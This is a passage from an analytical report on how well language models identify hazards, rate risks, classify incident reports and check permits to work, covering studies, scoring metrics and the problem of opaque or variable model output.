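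Photographs gave better results, at least with careful prompting. In *Prompt to Protection*, Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 16 pictures of American construction sites, in which a panel of 17 experienced professionals had identified 120 hazards. When asked only to list all the hazards, GPT-4.5 found 38% of those on the panel's list (recall), and 32% of the hazards it named were on the list (precision). The researchers then gave it a chart of ten energy sources that can injure people, such as gravity and pressure, and three worked examples, and told it to describe each scene before listing the hazards. Its recall rose to 86% and its precision to 59%.

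The three examples came from the same labelled collection as the test pictures, so part of the gain may come from showing the model what this panel counted as a hazard. That could be less useful on another site. Some of the remaining 41% of GPT-4.5's entries may also have been real hazards, because the scoring treated any hazard missing from the panel's list as a false alarm. Chaudhary and colleagues cite earlier studies in which construction workers missed about 40% of hazards. The 14% miss rate is lower, but it comes from a separate study.

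Other researchers have asked experts to judge the output, which avoids the need for a complete list. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 assess six consumer products, including fire extinguishers, window blinds and bath toys. It had to list the ways each product could fail, fill in a risk table, suggest precautions and advise designers, users and regulators. Product-safety professionals then rated its answers. ChatGPT generally did better at brainstorming failures and precautions than at the other tasks. Its answers contained errors and inconsistencies, and the professionals found its advice too generic and occasionally outlandish. Such ratings are good for catching bad suggestions, but someone reading a plausible list may not notice what it leaves out.

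An earlier experiment found useful and wrong statements in the same answer. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three increasingly complex versions of a water heater and marked every word of the answers themselves. Fifty answers contained something correct and useful, and 46 contained something incorrect, so at least 18 contained both. Errors appeared in 14 of 28 answers about the middle version and 29 of 44 about the most complex one.

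In one case, Diemert and Weber asked whether opening the inlet valve too early could overheat the water. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but added that the valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water. In fact, the incoming water helps cool the tank. An engineer who relied on that explanation could get the next question wrong. The experiment used GPT-3, so its error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

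Combinations of small warning signs are a harder test. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 scenarios with readings from several sensors. The models were almost always right when one reading was over its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were raised and each was still below its limit. Iqbal counted this as a failure, and many experienced operators would probably agree that several raised readings deserve attention. But a site procedure that contains only separate limits would not call for a warning either. The score therefore depends on whether the reference answer follows the site's written limits or an expert's judgement. The models included GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, so newer ones may do better.

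### Rating risks

Wu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with the newest models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that the driver did not ask for. The cases differ in circumstances such as the road, the weather, the speeds and who is nearby.

Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how often a situation arises (exposure), how badly people could be hurt (severity), and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm (controllability). A fixed table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. If the risk is low enough, the table gives "QM" instead, meaning ordinary quality management is sufficient. Because the table determines the result, a model's judgement matters only in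 the three ratings.

On 1,000 test cases, the best result for the final level was a macro-F1 of 0.261, from GPT-5.5. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. The maximum is 1. GPT-5.5 chose the right level in 41.5% of cases, and the most accurate model did so in 53.3%.

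The researchers also wrote a simple program for comparison, with rules such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. Its macro-F1 for the final level was only 0.171, but it beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. It beat 12 on severity and 13 on controllability. A company considering a language model for risk rating should make a similar comparison, because a few transparent rules may do as well and are much easier to check.

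Errors towards QM are the most worrying, because they can remove safety requirements that the car needs. With three examples in the prompt, the models together gave a QM rating to 14.9% of the cases that should have been A, B or C. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, this share rose to 41.0%. Yet at least six of the nine models became more accurate, including Qwen3.5-122B, whose accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3%. QM was common in the data, so choosing it more often could raise a model's accuracy, much as approving every permit did for the program at the imaginary site.

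The step-by-step instruction also had the opposite effect from the prompt change that Chaudhary and colleagues tested with photographs. They added worked examples and a list of energy sources, whereas Wu and colleagues kept the examples the same and added only the request for reasoning. The tasks differed too, so neither result supports a general rule about prompts, and a company would have to test the exact instructions it intended to use.

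Many of the errors came from the controllability rating. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h, with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought the driver could probably avoid a collision and rated the case B. The model gave the worst controllability rating, which raised the result to D. This error is cautious, but it would lead to spending money on protection that the engineers considered unnecessary.

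Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards plausibly but rate them badly, although the descriptions themselves received mixed scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored close to 1 for naming the people at risk, but no more than 0.200 for describing how the hazardous event would develop. They often left out the curve, the slippery surface or the surrounding traffic.

Some of those omissions may result from flaws in the test. In one published example, the reference answer places the car on a downhill road, but the scenario as printed does not mention a slope. The model described a straight road and lost marks for missing context. If its full input also omitted the slope, a model could have matched the reference answer only by luck. The low ratings might also partly reflect conventions that the engineers learned in calibration and that three examples could not convey. Even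 so, the best accuracy of 53.3% is far below the reviewers' 90% agreement.

By contrast, Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, reports that ChatGPT matched every reference answer for a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. The reference answer was the required performance level, a grade from a to e for how dependable a protective function has to be. Engineers derive it from whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether a person could avoid the harm. A closing gate can cause serious injury, but people are rarely in its way and can usually move, so the required level is c.

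The agreement was inevitable because experts compared ChatGPT's answers with the reference, revised the prompts where the two differed, and repeated this until they matched. This shows that experts who already know the answer can guide ChatGPT to it, but they would not know the answer for a new machine. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner. The experts gave ChatGPT much more explicit cues. The accuracy of ChatGPT's first answers would be better evidence of what it could do for an engineer. ChatGPT may also have seen the reference answers in training, since they come from a report published in 2017.

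### Following a written method

Some errors are easier to establish because the method of analysis is written down. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested Claude Opus 4.1 on human reliability analysis, which examines how operators might make mistakes in an emergency and how likely those mistakes are. They had the model invent two accidents at a nuclear plant, both starting with a leaking steam generator tube, and then analyse the operators' tasks using a method developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

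Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis. The accidents were technically coherent, with realistic alarms and complications such as a valve stuck open. But the model skipped the required account of events, the timeline and the task analysis, and went straight to a list of six possible operator failures. The experts said that analysts would normally treat the third and fourth failures as one, because operators alternate between cooling and depressurising the reactor. The fifth and sixth were already part of those two. The model also used terms from other methods, and called some failures "dominant" without calculating any probabilities.

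These errors would matter even if every sentence about the reactor were true, because splitting one task into several failures can change the calculated risk, and a reviewer cannot check how the model reached its conclusions without the intermediate steps. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out two other established types of safety analysis on their own.

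Hildebrandt and Arigi's test was limited because they gave the model no plant data. It had to combine what it had learned about many plants, and two of its pressure settings may not belong to the same design. A company could supply the correct data and the method's worksheets, which might prevent several of the errors, but Hildebrandt and Arigi did not test this.

### HARNESS and the review of work plans

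HARNESS is one of the closest published systems to a tool for checking work before it starts. Das, Wiggins and colleagues (2025) built it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for people who plan hazardous jobs at US Department of Energy sites. It compares a new work plan with 65,107 documents from 1990 to 2024, including incident reports, injury records and lessons learned.

The software summarises the plan and turns it into several differently worded searches. It then finds passages in the archive with a similar meaning by comparing lists of numbers, much as the classifier in the HSE study did. It discards weak matches, and a second model processes each remaining passage together with the search to rank the passages again. The software adds the highest-ranked passages to GPT-4o's prompt so that its answer can draw on real events.

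Other parts of the system list how the job could fail, with causes and effects, and extract the plan's pairs of hazards and controls, such as flammable vapour and a gas test. A matching program then checks how well the controls cover the hazards, and another links the proposed precautions to the laboratory's policies and outside regulations. The planner receives a report with relevant past events, missing hazards and controls, and an overall picture of the risk. Experts can correct the results.

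Matching a hazard to a control does not show that the control is adequate. The welding permit described earlier lists flammable vapour as a hazard and a gas test as a control, but the test will be eight hours old when work starts. Das and colleagues tested the search and the final report but give no separate results for the matching.

The researchers tested six search methods on five work plans. Each method returned its top ten documents for each plan. The researchers combined the results, and people marked up to 25 documents per plan for relevance. The scores below cover the first five results for each plan, or 25 results per method. The second column is the precision multiplied by 25.

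| Search method | Relevant results out of 25 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meaning, keywords and title, with reranking | 23 | 0.920 | 0.243 |
| Title of the work plan only | 22 | 0.880 | 0.234 |
| Keywords chosen by rules | 20 | 0.800 | 0.212 |
| Keywords only | 19 | 0.760 | 0.196 |
| Combined method with more keywords | 18 | 0.720 | 0.184 |
| Meaning only | 17 | 0.680 | 0.177 |

A recall of 0.243 is close to the maximum for five results, although it looks poor. A precision of 0.920 means that 4.6 of the first five documents were relevant on average. If those were 24.3% of all the relevant documents, each plan had about 19 (4.6 ÷ 0.243). Five results can include at most 5 of those 19, so recall could not go much above 0.26. A planner who read further down the list might find many of the others.

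However, the 19 relevant documents come from the 25 or fewer that people marked. If all six methods missed an important incident report, nobody marked it, so it did not lower the recall. The archive could contain many such reports. The full method also found only one more relevant document than a search for the plan's title, and five plans are too few to conclude much from that difference.

Das and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate 20 finished reports from 1 to 5 by comparing each with its work plan. The average was 5.0 for accuracy, 4.0 for clarity and usefulness, and 3.0 for completeness and specificity. Accuracy meant that the report's statements had a factual basis, so a report could score 5 for accuracy by describing one well-documented hazard correctly, even if it left out a potentially fatal one.

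Completeness is closer to what a site manager needs to know, but the score of 3.0 is only GPT-4's judgment of what was missing. No expert had listed the hazards in the 20 jobs, so the researchers could not count how many HARNESS caught or missed. A judge that reads only the plan and the report is unlikely to notice a buried cable that neither mentions.

A better test would use old plans for jobs that ended in accidents. Researchers could remove the accident report and all later documents from the archive, run HARNESS on the original plan, and see whether it named the hazard that caused the accident. They would also need plans for jobs without accidents, because otherwise a system that listed fifty hazards for every job would score very well, even though few planners would read its reports carefully.

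### AI models as judges

Researchers use AI judges because experts are expensive and two correct descriptions of a hazard may share few words. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-Max the expert's answer for each case and had it mark the models' written answers. The judge needs testing too, so they compared its marks on 180 answers with those of certified engineers. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks put the answers in the same order, was between 0.81 and 0.95 for the four qualities assessed.

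To check whether the judge favoured related models, they also had both Qwen3.6-Max and GPT-5.5 mark answers from two older Qwen models. The two judges' correlations with the engineers' marks differed by at most 0.027. Das and colleagues report no such checks for HARNESS, where GPT-4 judged reports produced partly by the closely related GPT-4o.

An AI judge's marks can correlate highly with the experts' marks and still be wrong. If the judge gave every report one mark too many, the correlation would be perfect, but some inadequate reports would pass. A company that used an AI judge to decide which risk assessments were good enough would also have to compare its marks with the experts' around the pass mark. Wu and colleagues' judge was also given the expert's answer, which would not be available for a new job.

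### Newer models and live permits

Several of these tests used models that are well out of date, such as ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4o, and nobody appears to have repeated them with the models of late 2026. The test by Wu and colleagues is the closest to a retest. It suggests that rating remained difficult for much newer models, at least for one car malfunction, but it does not show how they would perform on a HAZOP or a permit.

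Newer systems can produce a lot of material. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) presents a chemical engineering platform that uses AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. For an ammonia project, an agent drafted a HAZOP with 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 actions. It made 104 risk ratings, of which 59 were high or very high. According to the project's record, no HAZOP team has met and nobody has accepted any of the ratings. At five minutes per scenario, a team would need six hours to review the scenarios, before looking for anything the agent had missed. The ratings also use an assumed risk matrix, so a real site would have to redo them with its own definitions.

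No preprint appears to report a trial of AI approving live permits to work, although companies may have run such trials without publishing them or described them elsewhere. *PermitGPT* (2026) concerns construction permitting rather than permits to work. It takes a permit description and predicts likely hazards, the permits needed and the effects on the community. It is meant to support decisions by inspectors or municipal staff, who review its output. A company that wants to know how often an AI system would wrongly approve its permits to work will probably have to measure this itself, starting with a trial run.

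## Incident classification: applying a written scheme to a report

A site that rates burns from hot water as "unlikely" has usually based that rating on how many it has had before. That number depends on how someone classified the old incident reports. Software that classifies reports can therefore affect the next risk assessment, and the permit that relies on it, even if nobody uses the software to authorise work.

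### Four questions about one report

Suppose an operator writes, "Opened pump drain valve. Hot water splashed left forearm. Cooled and bandaged, returned to work." The company must answer four separate questions about this report.

An AI system that classifies an incident report has to code what happened, for example as a burn to the forearm from contact with hot liquid. Almost everything it needs for this is in the report. It also has to decide whether the law requires the injury to be recorded or reported, which depends mainly on the harm and the treatment.

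The company will also want to know the cause. Perhaps nobody had isolated the pump, or a pressure gauge was stuck at zero, or the operator opened the wrong valve. The report is consistent with all three. Finally, the company has to judge how bad the event could have been. That depends on the water's temperature and pressure and on where the operator's face was, none of which is in the report.

A written scheme makes the coding and the legal decision easier to validate because it specifies which facts determine the answer. Two people who disagree about whether a bandage counts as first aid can look it up, and a tester can write pairs of reports that differ only in the treatment given. A scheme can also list the facts that matter for cause or potential severity, but if the report omits them, someone has to ask the operator. A language model may instead produce a plausible cause, and a reviewer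 who has only the report cannot tell whether it is right.

### The US recording criteria

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator for workplace safety, requires employers to keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. The main test for what belongs in the log is 29 CFR 1904.7, *General recording criteria*, available in full on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Recording a case in the log is separate from reporting it to OSHA. Employers must do both for a work-related death, and must report it within eight hours.

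Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the employer first decides whether the injury is work-related and whether it is a new case. If both are true, the employer must record any case that led to death, days away from work, restricted work or a job transfer, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness. The employer must also record such a case if the diagnosis is cancer, chronic irreversible disease, a broken or cracked bone, or a punctured eardrum, even if none of these outcomes occurred. Further rules cover special cases such as needlestick injuries and hearing loss.

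Much of the precision comes from the definition of first aid, a closed list of 14 treatments. Closing a cut with butterfly bandages is first aid, whether a doctor or a colleague applies them, but stitches are medical treatment. The operator's burn would therefore stay out of the log if the report is complete. If a doctor later recommends a non-prescription painkiller at prescription strength, that is medical treatment and the company has to record the case. A classifier that processes each report only once would miss the change.

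The rule also covers some cases where information is missing. If a doctor recommends "light duty", the employer may ask whether the worker can perform all routine job functions and work the full shift. If the answer to either question is no, or the employer cannot get an answer, it must record the case as restricted work. Routine functions are those the worker performs at least once a week, so a program would need information about the worker's job as well as the injury.

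People can disagree about what even a closed list covers. OSHA's *Standard interpretations* includes a 2015 ruling that kinesiology tape, an elastic tape for muscles and joints, is not medical treatment beyond first aid. Other rulings deal with daily stretches and chipped teeth. A company could add these rulings to its test cases more easily than it could add an expert's unwritten sense of what seems serious.

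### The Edison Electric Institute's model

The recording criteria measure harm that occurred, so they do not apply when a heavy tool falls beside a worker and injures nobody. *Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) Model* (Hallowell, 2023) describes a scheme for such events, written for the Edison Electric Institute, the association of US investor-owned electric companies. The industry's rate of recordable injuries had fallen for a decade, while its rate of serious injuries and deaths had levelled off.

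The scheme has four yes-or-no questions. Was high energy present, meaning more than 500 foot-pounds? Was there a high-energy incident, meaning the energy escaped control and a worker was in contact with or close to it? Did anyone suffer a serious injury? Was a direct control present?

A direct control targets the particular energy source and still works if someone makes an unintentional mistake during the job. Examples are locking out a power supply, machine guards and fall protection. Training, warning signs and rules are not direct controls. By this definition, a signed permit is not a direct control either, although isolation is.

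| High energy? | High-energy incident? | Serious injury? | Direct control? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | High-energy serious injury or fatality |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Potential serious injury or fatality |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Capacity |
| Yes | No | No | No | Exposure |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Success |
| No | No | Yes | Not applicable | Low-energy serious injury or fatality |
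| No | No | No | Not applicable | Low severity |

In one of Hallowell's examples, a worker fell when a ladder slipped at a height of 10 feet. He bruised his leg and missed three days of work. A person of average weight exceeds the energy threshold at 4 feet, the injury was not serious, and nothing qualified as a direct control, so the event was a potential serious injury or fatality. If a harness had caught him, it would have been "capacity", meaning the control worked when needed.

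The hot-water report does not contain enough information to answer the first question. The scheme treats anything at or above 150°F (about 66°C) as high energy. At 90°C, with no direct control, the splash would be a potential serious injury or fatality, although the company would not have to enter it in the OSHA log. At 50°C it would probably be low severity. A classifier should ask for the temperature, because it cannot be inferred from the text.

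The table has no row for a high-energy incident that caused a serious injury despite a direct control, and a programmer working only from the table would have to notice the gap. The Edison Electric Institute's *Safety Classification & Learning Model*, a one-page decision tree, puts the question about injury before the one about controls, so such an incident goes into the high-energy serious class.

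The energy threshold can also give a potentially fatal near miss a low severity rating. A 1 kg spanner that falls 30 metres has about 217 foot-pounds of energy, well below the threshold of 500 foot-pounds (about 680 joules), but it could kill someone it hit on the head. This is partly deliberate. Hallowell argues that an imaginative analyst can find a way for almost any event to be fatal, so analysts should ask whether serious injury was the most likely outcome. But the evidence for the threshold is not entirely clear from his account. The main text gives 500 foot-pounds as the point at which serious injury becomes the most likely outcome, while a note to the appendix puts that point above 1,500 joules.

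### How much people agree

Before the scheme existed, the institute asked 113 practitioners whether each of four invented cases was a potential serious injury or fatality. All four involved an 8-pound tool at a height of 70 feet. The shares answering yes were 68%, 93%, 62% and 35%, yet the practitioners' average confidence was 4.6 out of 5.

Hallowell reports that agreement rose from 65% to 95% with the new scheme. The team that built the scheme reached the 95% on 40 real cases that it also used to refine the wording, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The 65% also matches the average share of yes answers in the survey. If agreement is measured as the share of people who gave the majority answer, it averages 72% across the four cases.

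The scheme may still be a large improvement, but people from other companies would have to apply it to new cases to show that. People can also agree on a classification and still be wrong about the danger. Slides in the Edison Electric Institute's *Safety Classification and Learning (SCL) Model* (2020) acknowledge that there is "no 'right answer' only what we can agree upon".

Percentage agreement can be misleading when one category is rare. Suppose two assessors each mark 20 of 1,000 reports as potentially fatal, but only 10 of these are the same reports. They disagree on 20 reports and agree on 980, which is 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

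κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each assessor marks 2% of reports, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ 0.0392, or about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa gives a better idea than the 98% raw agreement of how these assessors handle the dangerous reports, because they disagree on 20 of the 30 that at least one of them marked.

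Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis*, obtained kappas of 0.83 to 0.91 for a simpler task. The researchers divided French accident reports into short statements of fact, and two experts labelled each statement as a work situation, an unfavourable condition, an accident event or a consequence. Kappa was lowest for the chemicals and plastics industry.

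The labels depend only on what the report says. A machine is labelled part of the work situation unless the report describes it as defective, unsuitable or unguarded, which makes it an unfavourable condition. This stops people from inventing a cause because they know an accident followed. In one company's reports, 411 of the experts' 609 disagreements were about whether a statement described an event or its consequence. Many of these statements mentioned an impact on the body but no injury, and the guidelines classed them as events.

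In one study, models trained on 6,040 construction reports were tested on other industries without retraining. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each category, was about 85.7% for a language model adapted to the task and 75.0% for a model based on word frequencies. Results were worse and more variable on one company's reports, which contained about two statements each, compared with seven in a national database, and rarely mentioned unfavourable conditions. Better software would not help much with a report that contains no information about why the accident happened.

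### Automatic coding at national scale

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a machine-learning program in its annual injury survey since survey year 2014. The program assigns codes for occupation, type of injury, body part, event and source, which is the object or substance that did the harm. If a nurse strains her lower back catching a patient, the event is overexertion in catching and the source is the patient. The program assigns a code only if its confidence exceeds a set threshold, and people code the rest. In survey year 2014 it assigned 26% of occupation codes and no other codes. By survey years 2021–22 it assigned about 92% of all codes.

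*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) tested an early neural network on 1,000 cases. Three experts in different regions recoded each case without access to the original codes, and national experts settled disagreements. The table compares the network with the bureau's routine human coding from 2011.

| Code | Human accuracy | Network accuracy | Network macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
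| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% | 0.560 |
| Type of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% | 0.540 |
| Body part | 84.4% | 91.9% | 0.734 |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% | 0.444 |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% | 0.524 |

The network beat the routine coders on every code, but its macro-F1 was much lower than its accuracy, which suggests that it did worse on rare codes. Events were the hardest to code, although they may be the most useful for prevention. Part of the difficulty was the level of detail, since the network's accuracy rose to 86.7% with only the first two digits of each event code.

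Experts find the coding difficult too. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) reports that two experts coding the same description agree about 70% of the time. Measure gives the example of a "firefighter/paramedic", who fits two occupation codes with no obvious way to choose between them.

The network did better than the people whose codes it had learned from, probably because it trained on 1.2 million cases, so careless mistakes in different directions partly cancelled out. It would still learn a mistake that most coders shared. Measure also notes that there is no simple way to find and correct errors in so much training data.

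Staff have had to intervene when conditions changed. In 2020 they coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, because the disease was new and common. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new version of its injury codes, and the share of injury-type codes assigned automatically fell from 95% to 72%, according to its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). The bureau gives no reason there for the drop, but a confidence threshold should send more cases to people when the categories are unfamiliar.

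A chemical site could copy the bureau's threshold, independent recoding and manual fallback, but it should be more careful about copying the acceptable error rate. The bureau produces national statistics, in which a few wrong codes among hundreds of thousands make little difference, whereas a site may have only one report a year that warns of a fatal explosion.

### Language models on construction reports

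*Automatic Construction Accident Report Analysis Using Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Ahmadi, Muley and Wang, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and LLaMA 3 on 185 OSHA accident reports, which the researchers labelled themselves. Without examples in the prompt, the models had to identify the root cause, injury cause, body part, severity and time of each accident.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 overall, but Gemini Pro was best on injury cause and LLaMA 3 on severity and root cause. These models are old now, so the ranking matters less than what the researchers meant by the labels.

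In one report, a worker installing sprinkler pipes touched a live wire. His foreman pulled him off the ladder, and both fell. The reference answer gave "fall" as the injury cause and "electrocution" as the root cause. A safety investigator would want to know why the wire was live and whether anyone had isolated it. "Severity" meant only whether the accident was fatal. The test therefore mostly measured how well a model could code what happened, and a high score would not show that it could find causes or judge potential severity.

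The prompt let the models answer "unspecified" for root cause, but for injury cause it offered only electrocution, struck by, fall, and caught in or between. A chemical burn fits none of these, so a plant that reused the prompt would misclassify some of its most important reports. The models also ran at settings that allow varied answers, so the same report could receive a different code on another run.

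Some evidence suggests that causes are harder to extract than events. The safety software vendor myosh describes a study of Swiss healthcare incidents in which a language model was about 92% accurate on events and 72% on contributing factors. This is a second-hand account from another industry, but such a difference is likely if reports describe events more fully than causes.

### One thousand reports

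Imagine that a company receives 1,000 incident reports in a year, of which 20 describe events that could have killed someone. A classifier finds 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags 30 others:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Potentially fatal | 14 | 6 |
| Not potentially fatal | 30 | 950 |

The classifier labels 964 of the 1,000 reports correctly, so its accuracy is 96.4%. As with unsafe permits, accuracy is a poor guide, since a program that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate. The classifier's recall is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, and its precision is 14 ÷ 44, or about 32%. Its kappa against the correct labels is 0.42.

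The low precision is not a serious problem here. If a person needs five minutes to read a report, checking all 44 flagged reports takes less than four hours. The six missed events are worse, because nobody has a reason to look at them again.

Suppose the company lowers the threshold, and the classifier now finds 18 of the events but wrongly flags 50 reports. F1 falls from 0.44 to 0.41. A related score, F2, puts more weight on recall than on precision:

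F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

It rises from 0.56 to 0.61. The company has found four more potentially fatal events with about two extra hours of reading, which is surely worthwhile.

Some researchers have built classifiers for this purpose. *New Trends in the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (Orviz-Martínez, Pérez-Santín and López-Sánchez, 2025) describes one by Parikh and colleagues that flags potential serious injuries and deaths and uses the F2 score to favour recall. It relies on weak labelling, which generally means approximate labels from rules or other indirect sources instead of an expert's reading of each report. A high score against such labels could mean only that the model has learned the rules. The review also covers a system that predicts potential accident severity from safety records at an Indian steel plant. Across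 the field, the review finds poor data and little validation outside the original datasets.

### How a missed event affects later decisions

The consequences of missing six events depend on which six they are. Suppose 12 of the 20 potentially fatal events were dropped objects and 8 were gas releases, and the classifier found all the dropped objects but only two of the gas releases, perhaps because operators tend to describe a small leak in mild terms. After people removed the false alarms, the company's records would show two potentially fatal gas releases instead of eight.

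The next risk assessment uses those records. This company's matrix assigns a likelihood of 4 to an event that happens five or more times a year and 3 to one that happens one to four times. A gas release has a severity of 5, so the drop in likelihood lowers its score from 20 to 15. A supervisor could then approve work that should have gone to a senior manager, and the company might spend its prevention budget on tool lanyards when it also needed gas detectors.

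The error can also carry over into the next model. If developers train it on these records, six of the eight dangerous gas releases will have the label "not potentially fatal". If they also take the test labels from the records, a model that finds the same 14 events will have a recall of 100%, and the test will not show that it missed those six releases.

A random sample of 100 of the 956 unflagged reports has about an even chance of including none of the six missed events. It would be more efficient to read every unflagged report that mentions gas, or to compare the reports with gas detector alarm logs, which do not depend on an operator's choice of words. The company should also keep the original text, because a system such as HARNESS, which searches old reports by meaning, might still find a misclassified gas release.

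None of these checks would find an event that nobody reported. Hallowell notes that a low number of potential serious injuries may mean a company has good controls, or that its workers do not report near misses. His team therefore recommended using the scheme to learn from incidents before using it to measure performance. If managers reward a low count, workers have a reason to leave out details that would classify an event as serious. A classifier that works only from their reports will then make the site look safer than it is.

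## Opacity: why an unexplained decision is harder to assure

A decision is opaque when the people who must rely on, check or investigate it cannot find out the reasons for it. Suppose the company whose classifier missed six of eight gas releases found that the mild wording of the reports was the cause. It could then search the archive for similar wording. If nobody could find the cause, the company would have little idea what the classifier would miss next year.

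### Four sources of opacity

Opacity can come from a supplier's secrecy, a model too complex to read, output that varies between runs, or unwritten criteria, and each cause needs a different remedy.

A supplier may know why its permit checker refuses certain jobs but decline to tell its customers. For example, the product might add a hidden instruction to every request, telling the model to treat gas tests as valid for four hours. A site with a two-hour limit would not know about the conflict. Disclosure solves this problem, and a buyer can require it in the contract.

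Disclosure helps much less when a model is too complex to read. A large language model produces its output by calculating with billions of numbers, none of which stands for a rule such as "the gas test must be recent". Even if the supplier disclosed every number, people at the site would understand the model's decisions no better. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, note that a complete description of how any such program works is possible in principle but might be too unwieldy for a person to understand.

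Unwritten criteria are a problem even if the software is simple. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten years of decisions by issuing authorities who often refused hot work near the jetty in an east wind, but never recorded why. The model may base its refusals on the wind, or only on the name of the contractor who usually worked there. The supplier has no criteria to disclose, and testers cannot say which refusals were right. Somebody at the site has to decide on the criteria and write them down.

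| Source of opacity | Disclosure | Testing | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's secrecy | Cures it | Reveals behaviour, but not the reasons | No effect |
| Model too complex to read | Little help | Reveals behaviour in the cases tested | No effect |
| Output that varies between runs | Little help | Measures the variation | Reduce it, sometimes to nothing |
| Unwritten criteria | Nothing to disclose | No agreed answer to test against | No effect |

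### The same permit, a different answer

A language model builds text piece by piece. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software picks one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. When temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely piece, so the same permit should get the same answer every time.

In practice, a language model may give different answers to the same input. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which examined language models as safety evaluators, found that some changed their verdicts between runs even at temperature zero. Servers process requests in batches, and the software may choose different calculation routines depending on the traffic. This causes tiny numerical differences, which can change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely. One model, Mistral Large, changed 0.5% of its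 verdicts. At that rate, about 100 of the imaginary site's 20,000 permits a year would get a different answer on a second run.

Variation can be much larger in hazard analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had four models look for unsafe control actions, such as braking too late, in an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. They planned three runs for each model and system, at temperature zero but with different seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). The standard deviation of the number of actions found was at most 12% of the average in 11 of the 12 combinations, but 23.6% for DeepSeek-V3 on the landing system. The published averages for that combination are consistent with two runs, one finding 80 unsafe actions and the other 112. An engineer who ran the analysis only once would not know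 whether they had the shorter list.

Gemini 2.5 Flash found the same number of unsafe actions in every run, although the hazards may still have differed. Results varied more between models than between runs. Across the three systems, GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe actions and Claude Sonnet 4 found an average of 183.

A steady answer can also be steadily wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* asked models ten times how urgently each of 45 patients needed care. The results for two of them were:

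| Model | Right every time | Right sometimes | Never right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 5 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 21 | 20 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent largely because it gave the same wrong advice ten times. A site that chose its permit checker for consistency alone could end up with one that repeatedly gives the same wrong advice.

AI conclusions may vary most in difficult cases. In *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?*, three AI products gave opinions on medical liability. Their conclusions conflicted in 5 of 27 groups of repeated requests, and 4 of those 5 groups concerned the most complex cases.

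Researchers can use this variation to find cases near a decision boundary. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes doing so by classifying each piece of a police incident log five times at a temperature of 0.7. A permit checker could do the same and refer any split result to a person. At a temperature of zero, the checker would usually give the same answer every time for such a permit, which would hide that the result was nearly a tie.

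Variation also means a crew may be able to overturn a refusal by resubmitting the same permit. If a checker approves a particular unsafe permit in one run out of five, a supervisor who submits it five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵, if the runs are independent). Fixed settings would largely prevent this for identical text, but a reworded request might still be approved.

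### The argument from untested conditions

Suppose a checker always gives the same answer and has passed every test. There is still an argument against relying on it for every permit:

1. Permits must cover conditions that tests have not sampled.
2. Extending confidence to those conditions requires knowing what the decision depends on.
3. With an opaque system, nobody can find this out.
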